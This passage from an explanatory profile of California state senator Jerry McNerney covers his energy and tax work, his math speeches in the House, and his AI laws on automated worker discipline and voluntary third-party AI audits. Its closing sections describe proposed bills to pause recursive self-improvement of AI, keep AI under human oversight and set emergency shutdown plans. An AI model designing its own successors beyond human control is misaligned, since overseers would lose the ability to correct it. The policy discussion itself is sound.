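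The State Senate biography, which is his own office's description, also says that he "fought relentlessly" for the veterans' health facility near French Camp, just south of Stockton, which is now open. A project like this needs money from Congress and years of work by the Department of Veterans Affairs, so his part is difficult to separate from other people's.

### Energy and the book

McNerney supported cap and trade, which the House approved in June 2009 as part of a large climate bill. Under this system, the government limits total emissions and issues permits that add up to the limit, and companies can trade the permits. For example, two factories might each have to cut a ton of carbon dioxide, which would cost one of them $20 and the other $80. With trading, the first factory can cut two tons for about $40 and sell its spare permit to the second for $50. Emissions fall by the same amount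 as without trading, and each factory is $30 better off. The Senate never voted on the bill, so it did not become law.

In 2014 he also co-sponsored a much smaller bill, H.R. 4801, which would have required the Secretary of Energy to report on how insulating hot-water pipes affects energy and water use in federal buildings. Hot water left standing in an uninsulated pipe cools, so people run the tap until the water is warm again, wasting the cooled water and the heat that went into it. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill that June, but it did not become law either.

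In 2011 he and Martin Cheek published *Clean Energy Nation*, a book that argues for moving the United States away from fossil fuels. He later argued for climate action in the *Humanist*. His argument started from the more than 30 billion tons of carbon dioxide that over seven billion people emitted each year, a little over four tons per person.

### Votes that drew criticism

In July 2007 McNerney voted against a measure to stop the Drug Enforcement Administration from enforcing the federal ban on marijuana in the 12 states that allowed its medical use, including California. The measure failed by almost 100 votes, and supporters of medical marijuana criticised him. He may have been cautious because he had held his Republican-leaning seat for only six months, or he may have favoured strict drug laws. In 2013 he introduced a bill to expand programmes against methamphetamine abuse, but it did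 not become law.

By his last term, McNerney was voting reliably with his party. The news site FiveThirtyEight found that he voted with President Biden's position 100% of the time that term. Democratic leaders controlled what came to a vote, and many of their members had similar scores, but his record still doesn't fit well with his later description of himself as a moderate.

### Mathematics on the House floor

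House members can make one-minute speeches on any subject, and they often use them to praise constituents. By July 2014 McNerney had used more than ten of his to explain mathematics and science, according to the article from his congressional office. His subjects included matrix factorisations, vector bundles and a large telescope. He prepared the speeches with a legislative assistant, Shilpa Rajan, and hoped they would interest children in mathematics. He also said they briefly replaced the usual bickering with smiles.

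On 11 February 2014 he spoke about twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody then knew whether there are infinitely many. In 2013 Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, and other mathematicians, many of them working together online, quickly lowered that number. McNerney correctly gave the latest figure as 270. He added that mathematicians hoped to get below 100 that year, but they reached only 246.

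Another speech was less accurate. He announced "an algorithmic solution to the full Boltzmann equation" by Philip Gressman and Robert Strain of the University of Pennsylvania. The equation describes how a gas changes over time:

∂f/∂t + v·∇f = Q(f, f)

Here f is the density of molecules at a given time, position and velocity. Time has one dimension, and position and velocity have three each, which makes the seven dimensions he mentioned. The left side describes how molecules drift, and Q accounts for their collisions. Gressman and Strain proved that if a gas starts close to equilibrium, the equation has a solution for all later times and the gas quickly returns to equilibrium. The theorem is important, but it does not provide an algorithm for calculating the solution or cover gases that start far from equilibrium.

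His training had a more practical use in AI policy. FedScoop reported that at an October 2020 event he asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, could create data standards that reveal the biases in each dataset and a programme to test algorithms for bias. He was approaching bias as an engineer would, as something to measure before the government tries to regulate it.

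## What has he done in the California Senate, and what does he say about AI?

In his first two years in the State Senate, McNerney wrote two AI laws. Senate Bill (SB) 947 covers the use of software to fire and discipline workers, and SB 813 covers independent assessors of AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September 2026, after McNerney had narrowed each of them considerably. In December he made a much bolder proposal to temporarily pause AI that improves itself.

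### Taxes, the Delta and energy

As chair of the Revenue and Taxation Committee, McNerney has written several tax laws. SB 711 (2025) brought many state tax rules into line with federal ones for the first time in a decade. SB 1406 (2026) targets Californians who avoid sales tax on luxury cars by buying them through shell companies in Montana. His California State Senate biography also lists seats on the committees for energy, the budget, agriculture, veterans, and privacy and digital technologies. He also chairs a select committee on non-profits, though select committees mostly study a subject and don't decide bills.

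McNerney co-chairs the Delta Caucus, which has fought Newsom over a planned tunnel, about 45 miles long, that would carry water from the Sacramento River under the Delta to the pumps that supply farms and cities further south. In May 2025 Newsom proposed a law to speed up the project by simplifying permits and limiting legal challenges. He argued that delay raises the cost, already put at about $20 billion, and that the existing system is vulnerable to earthquakes and climate change. McNerney and other Delta legislators replied that the tunnel would harm the region's farms, fish and water quality, and that it should go through the normal reviews. The legislature left the proposal out of that year's budget and ended its 2025 session without passing it. The caucus has also obtained $90.2 million for the Delta and its levees, and up to $68 million for the canals that already carry water south.

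His energy laws continue his earlier career more directly. SB 86 (2025) extends a tax break for companies that manufacture clean-energy equipment, as his start-up, HAWT Power, set out to do. The state exempts approved manufacturers from sales tax on their machinery, which at the basic rate of 7.25% saves them up to $725,000 on a $10 million purchase. The law also adds fusion to the programme, and SB 925 (2026) requires the California Energy Commission to write a strategic plan for fusion. Pillsbury had hired him to advise its clients on fusion, among other subjects. SB 1168 (2026) requires the state's utility regulator to examine how much energy data centres use and whether other customers pay for it.

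### SB 7 and the veto

McNerney introduced SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 2 December 2024, the day he took office. The bill covered automated decision systems, meaning software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement about people, such as a program that ranks warehouse workers by speed. It excluded spam filters, calculators and databases.

The State Senate passed SB 7 by 27 votes to 10, and both chambers approved the final text in September 2025. That text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), covered much more than firing. Employers would have had to give workers written notice 30 days before starting to use a system that affected almost anything about their jobs, including pay, schedules, promotion and training. They would also have had to keep a list of every such system and tell job applicants if they used one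 in hiring.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. According to *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, he objected to the bill's "unfocused notification" rules because they would apply even to businesses with harmless tools. He also thought that some of the restrictions were too broad and that new state privacy regulations already covered part of the problem.

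The first objection is reasonable. A café that used software to suggest shifts would have had to give its staff a notice describing the data, the software's maker and any "key parameters" known to skew the results. Workers who receive many such notices may stop reading them. But only advance notice lets workers question a system before anyone loses a job because of it.

### How SB 947 differs

McNerney answered the veto by rewriting the bill. He introduced SB 947 on 2 February 2026, and the State Senate passed it in May by 29 votes to 9, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026). The Assembly followed on 30 August by 53 to 14, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), differs from SB 7 in these ways:

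| Subject | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | 30 days before a system starts | None |
| Job applicants | Employer must disclose use in hiring | No rule |
| Customer ratings | Banned as the only or main input | No rule |
| Human review | Reviewer considers the output and any other relevant information | A human must corroborate the decision, or the employer can't use the output |
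| Worker's own data | A copy of the last 12 months | A "meaningful, objective description" |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | Largely on the employer, once use of a system is shown |

Under SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a human must check the decision.

If a company's software recommends dismissing a delivery driver for slow work, a manager must compare the recommendation with the data behind it or with other evidence, such as the driver's personnel file. If the tracking data show that road closures caused the delays, the recommendation is misleading and the company can't use it. If the manager confirms the recommendation, the company must give the driver a separate notice in plain language along with the dismissal. The notice must state that the company relied mainly on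 the software and that a human corroborated the result. It must also name a contact, explain the right to a description of the data, and mention the ban on retaliation.

The rule that an employer must discard output it can't corroborate is stronger than anything in SB 7, which only required a review. But the review itself is weaker in one way, because SB 947 lets the reviewer use the same data that went into the system, while SB 7 required the reviewer to gather any other relevant information. A manager could confirm a warehouse worker's score by rereading the scanner log that produced it, which would catch a calculation error but might well miss a faulty scanner.

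Much of the law's effect will also depend on the word "primarily", which it does not define. An employer who treats a score as one factor among several does not have to give the worker the notice or the human check. But once someone shows that an employer used a system in a disciplinary case, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

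Two smaller changes in wording could matter. SB 7 would have stopped employers from using these systems to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights, such as joining a union. SB 947 forbids employers to "predict and take adverse action", so prediction alone may be legal. SB 7 would also have covered "deactivation", which means cutting a driver or courier off from an app. SB 947 mentions deactivation only once, in its section on enforcement, apparently as a leftover from an earlier draft. Most app-based drivers in California are legally contractors, so the new law probably doesn't help them.

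### Employers and unions

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The California Farm Bureau also objected, and its *Automated Decision-Making System, Tech Displacement Notification Bills Clear Senate* (2026) warned of new legal liabilities for employers.

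Employers won an important concession on liability. Earlier versions of SB 947 let workers sue for damages themselves (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026), but the final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so a company that wrongly dismissed 40 people would owe $20,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, which is not much for a large employer. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, so the total could be far higher, but only if an official brings a case. The law also changed the Commissioner's enforcement of the rules from mandatory to optional.

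Unions still treated the result as a victory. Their federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, said that SB 947 and three related laws put "guardrails on AI at work", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Unionised workplaces can opt out of SB 947 only through a collective agreement that explicitly waives the law and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

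### SB 813 began with legal protection for developers

McNerney's other main AI law, SB 813, changed even more. In *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, 2025), he presented it as a "third-way" model of oversight in which independent panels of experts would devise the safety standards. He also introduced SB 833, a bill on human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure.

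Under an early version of SB 813, the state's Attorney General would designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI systems. Developers of certified systems would get civil immunity for harms the systems caused, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0 on 29 April 2025.

Two days later a new version replaced immunity with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). If a certified medical app recommended a dangerous dose and a patient was injured, immunity would defeat the patient's claim against the developer, however careless the developer had been. Under the presumption, the court would start by assuming that the developer had been careful, but the patient could present evidence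 against that. People suing for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would have helped developers much less than immunity.

By January 2026 the plan no longer included the Attorney General. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a new AI Standards and Safety Commission and names the bill's sponsor as Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI. In June McNerney began coordinating the bill with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The commission was then still meant to write voluntary safety standards for a range of industries, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission from the bill. The State Senate approved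 the final version 37 to 0, and Newsom signed it on 9 September.

### What SB 813 does now

The enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets rules for the assessors but no safety standard that an AI system has to meet.

The assessors are "independent verification organisations", which can be companies, universities, non-profits or other auditors. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations apply for this status, what qualifies them and when they lose it. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider the applicant's technical expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest, and it must draw on existing national and international standards. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

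Assessors may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. This still leaves a conflict of interest, because a company can choose its assessor and may prefer one with a reputation for leniency. The agency can suspend an assessor whose conduct casts doubt on its integrity, so a lot will depend on how closely officials monitor assessors.

The scheme is voluntary, so no developer has to hire an assessor or undergo an audit to build or sell AI in California. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements", but SB 813 contains none. McNerney's office calls SB 813 "the first such AI safety law in the nation". That may be right for a state system of designated assessors, but StateScoop also reports that Illinois had already enacted a law in July requiring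 major frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year.

Dropping the liability protection also removed companies' main reason to volunteer. Under the remaining clause on lawsuits, if someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Oddly, the clause refers to the audit having taken place, not to its outcome.

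### Who supported SB 813 and who opposed it

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, objected to that clause in a letter to McNerney on 25 August. It argued that companies would feel pressured to get audits as a defence against lawsuits, which would undermine the voluntary scheme. The bill also didn't explain who "identifies" a standard or how a court should tell which one applies.

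The second complaint is stronger than the first. The clause probably changes little, because courts already consider whether a defendant followed common industry practice, without treating that as decisive. But the final text is still unclear about how a standard becomes an identified one. Under the law, failing to meet a standard does not create liability on its own. The association had wanted the same assurance for companies that skip the audit altogether, but the law does not explicitly give it.

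The association also argued that it was too early to license assessors because California had not decided which uses of AI need outside checks. It objected that the bill set no minimum experience for assessors and did not require anyone to validate their methods. It preferred that companies assess their own systems and manage the risks internally. The August amendments met some of its demands by removing the commission and the state's own safety standards. The association welcomed these changes but still opposed the bill.

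OpenAI is a member of the association, yet it supported both SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). It also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. Several AI safety groups backed SB 813, according to the California Assembly's *SB 813*. They probably saw the law as a foundation, because if a later law makes audits compulsory, California will already have a way to decide who is fit to do them.

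### What he says about AI risk

McNerney's language on AI has become more urgent. In Congress he talked about measuring bias and helping agencies adopt AI, and he presented the first version of SB 813 as a way to foster both innovation and safety. When Newsom signed the bill, McNerney said that AI "has the potential to improve our lives" but poses significant risks without effective guardrails. He added that news from that week had revealed "real threats to humanity" from the strongest AI systems when they work with AI agents. His office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* does not identify the news he meant. Newsom also cited "recent incidents" in his announcement.

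McNerney said that California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks. He was also due to speak about AI safety risks to world leaders and AI experts at the United Nations in New York on 24 September, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *McNerney speaking at United Nations on AI safety risks*.

### The proposed pause on self-improving AI

On 7 December 2026, as a new legislative session opened, McNerney introduced a bill to pause the development of recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. His second bill would have outside evaluators keep AI development under constant human oversight, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). An earlier bill, almost certainly SB 813, provided for these evaluators. If so, McNerney moved to make their use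 compulsory three months after SB 813 became law as a voluntary scheme, and the software industry was right to worry about where it would lead.

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package containing the moratorium, stronger human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI. The shutdown plans are probably McNerney's too, since they are in the same package as his moratorium, but KTVU does not link them to a particular senator.

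State Senator Josh Becker introduced a separate bill the same day. It would require developers of frontier models to report every month on how they use their computing power, and would let the state's emergency services office limit their research if progress threatened security or human control. Becker's bill would let officials wait for evidence of danger before they act, whereas McNerney's would impose a pause first. A pause is simpler and doesn't depend on officials noticing the danger in time, but it needs a clear definition of what has to stop. Engineers already use AI to write code and run experiments for new models, so McNerney's bill will have to specify how much of that work AI can do before it counts as self-improvement.

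The idea is closer to the political mainstream than it would have been in 2024, when Newsom vetoed a broader bill on frontier AI. On 18 November 2026, he recommended that California gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). But term limits end his governorship in January 2027, so if the legislature passes McNerney's bills, the next governor will decide whether to sign them.
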